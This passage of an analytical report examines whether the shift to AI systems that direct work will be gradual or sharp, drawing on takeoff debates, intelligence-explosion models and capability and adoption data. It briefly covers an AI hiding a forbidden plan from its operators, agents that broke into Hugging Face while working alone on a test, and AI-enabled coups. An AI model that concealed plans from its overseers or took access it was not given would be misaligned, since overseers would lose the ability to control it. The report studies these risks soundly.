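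American federal law gives workers no general right to a human review. A California bill, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, would have required human oversight of promotions, discipline and dismissals, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Discrimination law still applies. *From Hire to Fire* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over forty sued the company that made the screening software after he was rejected for more than a hundred jobs. The court let the claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, so a software supplier may have to defend decisions that employers made with its product.

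### Could AI direct human labour before robots are common?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note, argue that advanced AI could greatly speed up physical production. They expect this to happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Robots then replace the workers in fully autonomous factories, and nanotechnology comes last. Davidson kept human labour as the first stage in a later conversation with Will MacAskill, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

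The order is plausible because billions of people can already do physical work, while somebody would have to build the robots. It also depends on AI being a better manager than the people it replaces. Luna wasn't, but Davidson and Hadshar have much more capable systems in mind, so Luna's losses are only weak evidence against their view. A fairer test would compare the output of similar workers doing the same job under an AI manager and a human one. Neither Project Vend nor Luna's shop included such a comparison.

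Good directions also have to make a large difference. Suppose the photographer in Hamburg spends six hours of an eight-hour day travelling and taking pictures, and two hours planning and correcting mistakes. Perfect instructions would save at most those two hours and raise output by a third (8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33). The gain could be much larger for someone who can't do the job without instructions, such as a novice repairing a machine. The first stage could therefore raise output a lot in skilled work that few people know how to do, but only a little in work that is mostly lifting, driving or waiting.

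Finally, an AI can direct people only if they cooperate. Many people applied to RentAHuman, so money would probably attract plenty of workers at first. But if AI made planning and design cheap while robots remained scarce, the supply of human manual labor would limit what AI could get done. Workers could then ask for higher wages, or strike, and an AI that depended on them would have to bargain. They would lose much of that bargaining power once robots could do the same work.

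## Should the transition be gradual or sharp in theory?

Workers might lose that bargaining power over thirty years or over two. A sharp transition is a change much larger or faster than the earlier trend would lead one to expect, while a gradual one stays close to the trend. The move from AI tools to AI systems that direct others involves at least four changes, and each can be gradual or sharp on its own:

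- **Capability:** what AI systems can do.
- **Use:** how much work people give them.
- **Authority:** what people let them decide without asking.
- **Power:** who ends up able to bring about results or to get others to act.

Suppose the bicycle company's agents get slightly more reliable every month for two years. The owner gives them a few more jobs each month but still approves every purchase. Then, one busy day, the owner ticks a box that lets the orchestrator spend up to €5,000 without approval. The orchestrator's authority jumps immediately, although its software is the same as the day before.

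Power may shift even later. While the company employs two analysts, the owner can switch the agents off and carry on. Once both have left and the owner hasn't replaced them, the company can't produce a market report without the orchestrator's supplier, which can then raise its price.

Capability can also jump while use grows slowly, because a developer may release a much better model that companies take years to put to work. People who disagree about whether the transition will be sharp are sometimes talking about different changes, some about capability and others about use.

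### The takeoff debate

Writers on advanced AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, his categories are slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

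Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, roughly six times the usual rate. AI Impacts looked for past times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, both before 3000 BC, though estimates of output that long ago are rough.

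Christiano expects a slow takeoff for two reasons. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. And a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an effect. If he is right, the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the most powerful systems arrive. The same argument implies that companies will buy clumsy orchestrators that direct three sub-agents long before anyone can build one that runs a research department.

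The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is the most awkward evidence against Christiano's case for a gradual transition. The two have similar brains, but only humans build power stations. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful.

Yudkowsky accepts that forerunners exist but denies that they have nearly as much effect as what follows them. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but don't get 10% of the way to the Moon. Small improvements can also change what it makes sense for a system to do. An AI that could hide 95% of a forbidden plan from its operators would have good reason to behave, since they would probably catch it. A slightly more capable AI that could hide the whole plan might go ahead.

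Yudkowsky also doubts that economic output would give much warning. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but testing, approval and manufacture take far longer, so designing it in an hour would hardly speed up its release. On this view, institutions hold back the effects of AI until it is capable enough to bypass them, and economic growth stays near its trend until shortly before a catastrophe.

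Output can also jump without any jump in technology, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output, and that amount triples every year while the rest of the economy stands still. Total output grows by 2% in the first year, 6% in the second and 90% in the fifth. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but at first it is too small to affect the total much.

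Christiano's argument for a gradual transition applies best to the use of agents. Companies bought weak agents before strong ones existed, largely because waiting for a person slowed them down. The argument applies less well to authority and power, which often shift at thresholds. If an orchestrator can almost run a department, the owner still depends on the department's staff until it can run the department completely.

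### When does AI research speed itself up?

Much of the case for a sharp transition depends on AI improving AI. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first, people supply the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as fast.

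In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and proposed that each side write down its expected returns as a curve. The two sides could then say which historical evidence would prove them wrong.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

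Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. It is still harder than the first, but two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. If each doubling keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each will take 75% as long as the one before. All the doublings together will then take no more than eight months, however many there are. In reality, physical limits would eventually end the process.

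A number called r captures the difference. It is the number of times the software doubles in efficiency, or gains an equivalent amount of ability, when the total research done so far doubles. In this simple version, with fixed hardware and fully automated research, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, keeps a steady exponential pace if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

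The transition could be fast even if r is low. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but Forethought calculates that the software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year, much faster than people were used to. Davidson's earlier forecast also described a fast transition without any single leap. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he forecast about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do them all.

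*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. With averages from those fields, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That calculation assumes full automation from the start, no other bottleneck and an r that doesn't fall. The estimates of r are very uncertain, and in two of the three fields the 90% interval includes values below 1. The estimates use data from years when researchers also got much more computing power, which probably makes r look higher than it would be with fixed hardware. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those would raise r.

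Self-sustaining acceleration depends on more than full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds up two effects of better algorithms. Further improvements may become harder or easier to find, and the AI systems that look for them become more capable. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up the discovery of new ones by more than 1% in total. The paper calculates that, to meet this condition, each extra point on the capability index it uses would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. It roughly estimates the actual gain at 9%, so the feedback exists but is not yet strong enough.

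Several things could prevent an intelligence explosion, including a shortage of computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether extra AI researchers can make up for such a shortage. If they can't, effective research effort reaches a limit no matter how many researchers are added. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could have set one off, which is implausible. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large an experiment has to be before its results carry over to the biggest models.

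How fast AI research accelerates may also depend partly on how well AI systems direct one another. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into useful parts, have them done at the same time and recombine the results. These are an orchestrator's jobs, and current models are worst at recombining the results.

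How sharp the transition is also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capability can't head towards infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but a major training run takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades. Ord considers it plausible that capability would grow exponentially at a steady human speed, then at a climbing rate, then exponentially at machine speed, and finally plateau. The transition would be sharp while the growth rate was climbing, even if growth never came close to infinite.

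Hardware and the wider economy could add to the feedback. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explode within six years. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it shows that growth could explode before AI automates most of the economy.

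Everything above concerns capability. The four models below use made-up numbers to illustrate how small changes in capability or behaviour could affect use, authority and power.

### Illustration 1: deciding what to delegate

Let the cost of doing a task oneself be 1, the cost of checking the AI's work be c, and the chance that the AI gets it right be p. An owner who delegates always pays for the check and, if the AI has failed, also does the task. The average cost is c + (1 − p), which is below 1 when

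p > c

The owner should therefore delegate a task once the AI's reliability exceeds the cost of checking the work divided by the cost of doing the task.

If c is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the company's tasks, the share of tasks the owner delegates equals the reliability, p. When reliability rises from 50% to 60%, so does the share delegated. But if c is 0.55 for every task, the same improvement raises the share from 0% to 100%. In an intermediate case, c is spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.6, and each extra percentage point of reliability in that range raises the share by ten points.

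Documents might take similar effort to check because a company requires the same review for all of them. The effort of checking could also fall for many tasks at once. When mathematicians can run a proof through the proof checker Lean, checking it takes almost no effort, so delegating proofs becomes worthwhile even if the AI usually fails. AI use can then jump without any improvement in the AI.

The model assumes that the AI's own work is free, that the owner knows the AI's reliability, p, that checks catch every error, and that a failed attempt does no harm. The AI gains authority when the owner stops checking its work. Suppose checking costs 0.2 and an error that slips through costs 5. Checking costs 0.2 + (1 − p) on average, while not checking costs 5 × (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.95. A careful owner reviews every result at 94% reliability and none at 96%, so the AI gets the final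 say over all tasks of this kind at once. If an error costs 50 instead, the owner should keep checking until reliability reaches about 99.6%.

### Illustration 2: finishing a long job

Errors build up over a long job, as they do when an instruction passes through several agents. An agent that gets each of n steps right with probability p finishes the whole job correctly with probability pⁿ. The table shows the chance of success on a 50-step job, and how many steps a job can have before the chance of success falls to half.

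| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step job | Length of job that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% looks like a small improvement, but it turns an agent that nearly always fails the job into one that usually succeeds. Ord similarly notes that as an agent approaches perfect reliability, the average time between its failures heads towards infinity, while the share of answers it gets right simply approaches 100%. The same progress can look explosive on one scale and unremarkable on another. Both measures cover only the tasks in the test, so an agent that never fails at routine office work could still be poor at learning something new.

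Combining this with the first illustration makes the jump sharper. Suppose checking a finished 50-step report takes 30% as much work as writing it. At 97% reliability per step, the agent succeeds 22% of the time, so the owner should write the report. At 98%, it succeeds 36% of the time, so the owner should delegate all 50 steps.

This model assumes that every step matters, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If checks fixed half of the errors, the success rate on a 50-step job at 95% reliability per step would rise from 8% to 28%, so the agent would become useful earlier and less suddenly. An agent that usually fails at 50-step jobs may also be good enough for five-step ones, which gives people a reason to delegate short jobs long before long ones.

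### Illustration 3: how far a delegation chain spreads

Let R be the average number of further assignments that each assignment in a delegation chain leads to. The first leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on, so the average chain contains

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

assignments. That is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. At 0.95 it is already 20. From R = 1 upwards, the average has no limit except the budget, although some chains still die out early by chance.

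R might rise because agents get better at splitting jobs, or because a developer adds an instruction that encourages them to delegate. Either change could be too small to notice in a single agent. The person in charge would notice the effect when the bill arrived or when people could no longer read the log.

Venkatesh and Cui describe their groups of agents with the same kind of threshold. Their chains include corrections and disagreements as well as delegated tasks. When they doubled the number of agents, the largest chains grew by about 80% on average, until limits on context, budget and task depth cut them off. But 68% of the runs with the most intense activity failed. A sudden increase in a chain's length therefore gives its first agent more subordinates without necessarily improving the results.

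The formula assumes that R is the same at every level. In practice, R should be lower further down the chain, since an agent reading one dealer's website has little to delegate. A limit on the chain's length also removes the threshold. If delegation must stop after ten rounds, the average chain has about 7 assignments when R is 0.9, 11 when it is 1, and 19 when it is 1.1. The average then rises smoothly around R = 1, though it would still exceed 2,000 assignments at R = 2.

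### Illustration 4: turning a lead into a win

Suppose two companies with strengths x and y compete for a single contract. A common way to write the first company's chance of winning is

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m determines how much a lead affects the chance of winning. A company with a lead of 55 to 45 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. So when m is high, a modest improvement can turn an even contest into a likely win.

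The value of m is probably low in a local market where customers have different tastes, and it is high in a winner-takes-all contest that the better side almost always wins. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. In the model's terms, they expect m to be high there.

The model assumes one prize and two competitors, and it holds their strengths fixed. A real competitor that fell behind might spend more, copy the leader or ask a regulator to intervene. A leader that won might use the prize to increase its lead in the next contest. The result also depends heavily on m, and the model provides no way to determine m for the contests that matter most.

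### What would smooth the jump?

Slow institutions can spread a change out over time. If some companies adopt orchestrators this year and others wait for their insurers, regulators or staff to agree, total use rises gradually even if each company switches overnight. But delay can also cause a sudden jump. Suppose a regulator forbids delegation while the AI's reliability rises from 50% to 90%, and checking costs are spread evenly as in the first illustration. On the day the ban ends, use goes from zero to 90% of tasks. The regulator could avoid this by permitting low-risk tasks first and others as evidence accumulates. In Yudkowsky's more extreme version, the AI bypasses the institutions instead of waiting for permission.

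Human bottlenecks work similarly. As Gwern argued, a job can go no faster than the step that still needs a person. Whoever does that step also keeps some bargaining power, because the job stops without them. Automating the step removes both the limit on speed and the bargaining power, even if the step was a small part of the work. Chan and colleagues report that, in theory, hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an intelligence explosion if automation of the other tasks advances quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard or how much they will slow research.

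AI's capabilities are uneven, so it becomes worth using for different tasks at different times, which should make its use spread more gradually. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to an apple-picking robot. A robot that can reach only the low branches may clear them quickly, but its speed is little help in predicting when it will reach the high ones. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that AI could improve rapidly at AI research without improving as fast at most other valuable work. The economy would then change gradually despite the sharp change in one capability.

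However, unevenness can also hide how close a system is to doing a whole job. If an orchestrator can split a market report, brief its sub-agents and check their work but can't merge the results, the owner still needs somebody to merge them. An improvement in merging alone would then let the owner hand over the entire job at once.

Rivals close behind the leader would do the most to make a shift in power gradual. In the fourth illustration with m at 10, a leader with a strength of 55 wins 88% of the time against one rival with 45, but only 45% of the time against nine of them. If two of those rivals could act with a combined strength of 90, the leader would win less than 1% of the time. Chan and colleagues expect that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power for this kind of reason.

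Rivals give less protection against one company dominating when progress is faster. A company three months behind has about 84% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only an eighth if it doubles every month. Ord gives this widening gap as one reason self-improving AI makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. To keep up, rivals would need to join forces or shorten the delay by getting access to the leader's models or learning its methods sooner.

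## Has the transition been gradual or sharp so far?

Of the four changes, capability has the longest record. METR's estimates cover models going back to 2019, while detailed figures on authority start only in late 2025, and nobody publishes a regular measure of power. A sharp transition should appear in such records as a bend or a step, although the way progress is measured can create or hide a bend.

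### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length means how long a human expert would take, not how long the model takes. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

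*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the long-run doubling time hardly changed, at 196 days. But growth has sped up. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 230 days) and has grown about tenfold a year since (doubling every 110 days).

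Epoch AI also found that capabilities began improving faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer in the same few months, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. One of Epoch AI's measures, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training had not focused on this kind of test.

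The faster pace surprised even careful forecasters. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra then called her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

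This one result is weak evidence of a further break, though. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the horizon the model would have reached if horizons had simply kept doubling every four months (7.7 hours) or every seven months (6.4 hours).

METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. People had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the times for the rest were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart is therefore good evidence of the average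 pace over several years, but it can't reliably show whether the latest model made a leap.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this range in roughly 2023 and 2024, which could explain part of the apparent acceleration, but not why growth stayed fast afterwards.

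*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker where the work needed judgment. When asked to design new evaluations for METR, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. An orchestrator needs this kind of judgment to decide whether a chapter on competitors is good enough.

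In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so capability at real work may be changing more gradually than the chart suggests.

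### Did progress break its trend in 2026?

The clearest bend appears in a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published this loss for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using OpenAI's own code as the unseen text.

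Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

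One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The flat stretch before 2026 fits this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of the gains in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

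The change in 2026 would still be sharp if OpenAI was only catching up on a backlog of ideas, but the pace should then drop in 2027 once the backlog is used up. If AI systems are speeding up the research instead, the pace should hold or increase.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and METR has a similar index called MCI. Both stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss departed from its trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

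Capability scores can also rise while loss stays about the same. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so leaves the loss unchanged. Kaplan (2026) also notes that loss misses such gains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Of the two measures, only the capability indices showed the acceleration around 2024, and only loss showed the one in 2026.

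METR also studied how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. That would be the feedback behind many predictions of a sharp transition. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

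Another possible sharp break is in the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this at probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The same team's earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because the model got close to the maximum score on the tasks, but even the bottom of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

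### Why can a model go from never to always?

The sharpest change in late 2026 came in a hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network just months earlier, in April. However, the harder test had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

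A pass-or-fail test can make steady progress look like a leap, because a model that completes 19 of 20 steps gets the same score as one that completes none. Small gains in reliability per step can also greatly raise the success rate on a long task. If an attack takes 20 steps and each must succeed, a model that is 89% reliable per step succeeds about 10% of the time, and one that is 99.5% reliable succeeds about 90% of the time.

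A small number of runs can exaggerate the difference further. A model with a 10% chance of success per run has about a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, and a model with a 90% chance of success is equally likely to succeed in all ten. If both happened, the measured success rates would be 0% and 100%. Recording how many steps each model completed would show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to finishing the task.

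But gradual progress in a model's skill can cause a sharp change in what its user can do to others, so the leap isn't just an illusion of scoring. If stealing a company's data takes twenty steps, the company may lose its data only when an attacker completes the last one.

### How fast is AI use growing?

Surveys of businesses and workers show AI use rising gradually. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from 45% a year earlier. Daily use rose from 10% to 16% over the same period.

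The share of companies that report any effect of AI on their operating profit has not risen. It was 37% in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, compared with 39% in its 2025 survey.

These surveys would miss much of the transition this report is about. The bicycle company counts as an AI user from the day its owner first asks a chatbot about prices, and its survey answer stays the same when the owner later hands the whole market report to an orchestrator.

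The change was much faster inside OpenAI, a leading developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than the people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. The ratio had at least tripled in about ten weeks. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once, including sub-agents.

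That is a sharp rise in use, but it doesn't mean that research tripled, because an agent that spends all night retrying a failed experiment adds to the total just as a successful one does. OpenAI's computing power also grew over the period, so researchers could run agents more even if the agents had not improved.

In the same company's figures, the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help rose more steadily (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

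| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Data from two dates can't show whether the rise was smooth or came mostly with one new model. The October averages also hide large differences between jobs. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users.

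### How much do people let agents decide?

The best public figures on authority come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people use Claude Code. One measure is the length of a turn, which is how long the agent works before handing control back to the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, the duration rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was fairly smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that users were extending their trust gradually, perhaps to models that could already have handled more.

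The other measure is how often users approve actions in advance. Claude Code normally asks before certain actions, such as running a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 previous sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

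A user who approves everything in advance hands over authority for that session all at once. The average rises slowly because people do this at different times and for different jobs. The figures come from one product, used mostly by programmers, and predate the strongest models of late 2026. The comparison between new and experienced users isn't a trend over time, since people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

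OpenAI reported that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up only a small part of what its agents produced. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

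Records of what users approve can't show authority that agents take for themselves. Such records would have listed the agents that broke into Hugging Face as working alone on a test.

### How many agents work together?

Anthropic's compiler project used 16 agents in February 2026, and OpenAI reported a run of about 10,000 that September, roughly 625 times as many. If these two runs formed a trend, the number of agents would be doubling about every 23 days, and somebody would be running about 600 million agents on a single job by September 2027.

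The calculation mostly shows why selected demonstrations can't establish a trend. Companies choose how many agents to run largely according to their budgets, and they publicise the runs that went well or set a record. The apparent growth rate depends just as much on the starting point. Cursor's browser project had already run hundreds of agents at once in January, so growth measured from there would look far slower. To find a trend, researchers would need monthly counts of agents in ordinary runs, including failed ones. OpenAI's data on researchers who run four or more agents come closer to this than figures from any record-breaking run.

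### How unusual would a sharp transition be?

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2020) examined how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. It covered 38 trends, such as the length of suspension bridges and the explosive power of a given weight of bomb. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a well-supported jump of at least a hundred years. The first nuclear weapons caused one of these larger jumps.

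The researchers picked many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so 12 in 38 is probably an upper limit on the share of all technology trends with one. Many of the trends also covered centuries. On average, a trend had about one large jump per thousand years, so a large jump in any given year is very unlikely.

The same method gives a rough idea of how large the breaks in AI are. The table assumes that METR's horizon doubles every four months, and it assumes nine months at the new rate for OpenAI's loss.

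| Measure | What happened | Lead over the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | From 5 to 12 hours in 2.5 months | About 2.5 months |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell by about 0.117 in nine months | About 4.6 years |
| Horizon without written reasoning | Probably 15 to 40 minutes, against a forecast of 30 by the end of the decade | Roughly three years |

None of these reaches ten years, and the loss improved over several models rather than in one step. By AI Impacts' standard, AI capability has sped up but has not yet made a discontinuous jump. But in a fast-moving field, a jump must be very large to meet that standard. At one doubling every four months, ten years of progress means 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase in task length. A much smaller jump could still leave companies and governments with no time to adapt.

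The evidence for a gradual change is strongest for use across the economy, and the limited data on authority also suggest a gradual change. METR's chart shows steep but fairly regular growth, with one change of pace around 2024. The signs of a sharper change all date from 2026 and come mainly from OpenAI: its loss, its model's ability to reason without writing, its agents' running time and its success on the British test network. Other developers may have had similar results without publishing them, or OpenAI may have had more catching up to do.

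### What has nobody measured?

No public data series separates companies that use AI as a tool from those that let it assign work, although one survey question could collect this information. There is also no regular data on how much money agents may spend without approval, how many sub-agents a typical orchestrator starts, or how often a person overrules an orchestrator. The companies that supply agents could collect most of this from their own logs.

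Power is harder to measure because it depends on what would happen if the agents stopped. A company might give its orchestrator little formal authority and still be unable to work without it. Researchers could ask firms to do a job without agents for a week, as some already rehearse for power cuts, and record how much work gets done and who can still do it. Repeating this each year would show whether dependence grew gradually or rose suddenly, for example when the last analyst left.

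## Which people gain power when AI replaces subordinates?

If the owner of the bicycle company wants to hide a fault in the brakes, an analyst can refuse to write the report. Once agents have replaced the analysts, the report may go out without anyone objecting. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the same point about countries in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and these people's ability to refuse orders spreads power through society.

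### How much does refusal restrain a leader?

Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people, a single refusal stops it, and each person independently refuses with probability 2%. The plan goes through with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI agents that never refuse replace 90 of the people, the probability rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, even though each of the remaining ten is as likely to refuse as before.

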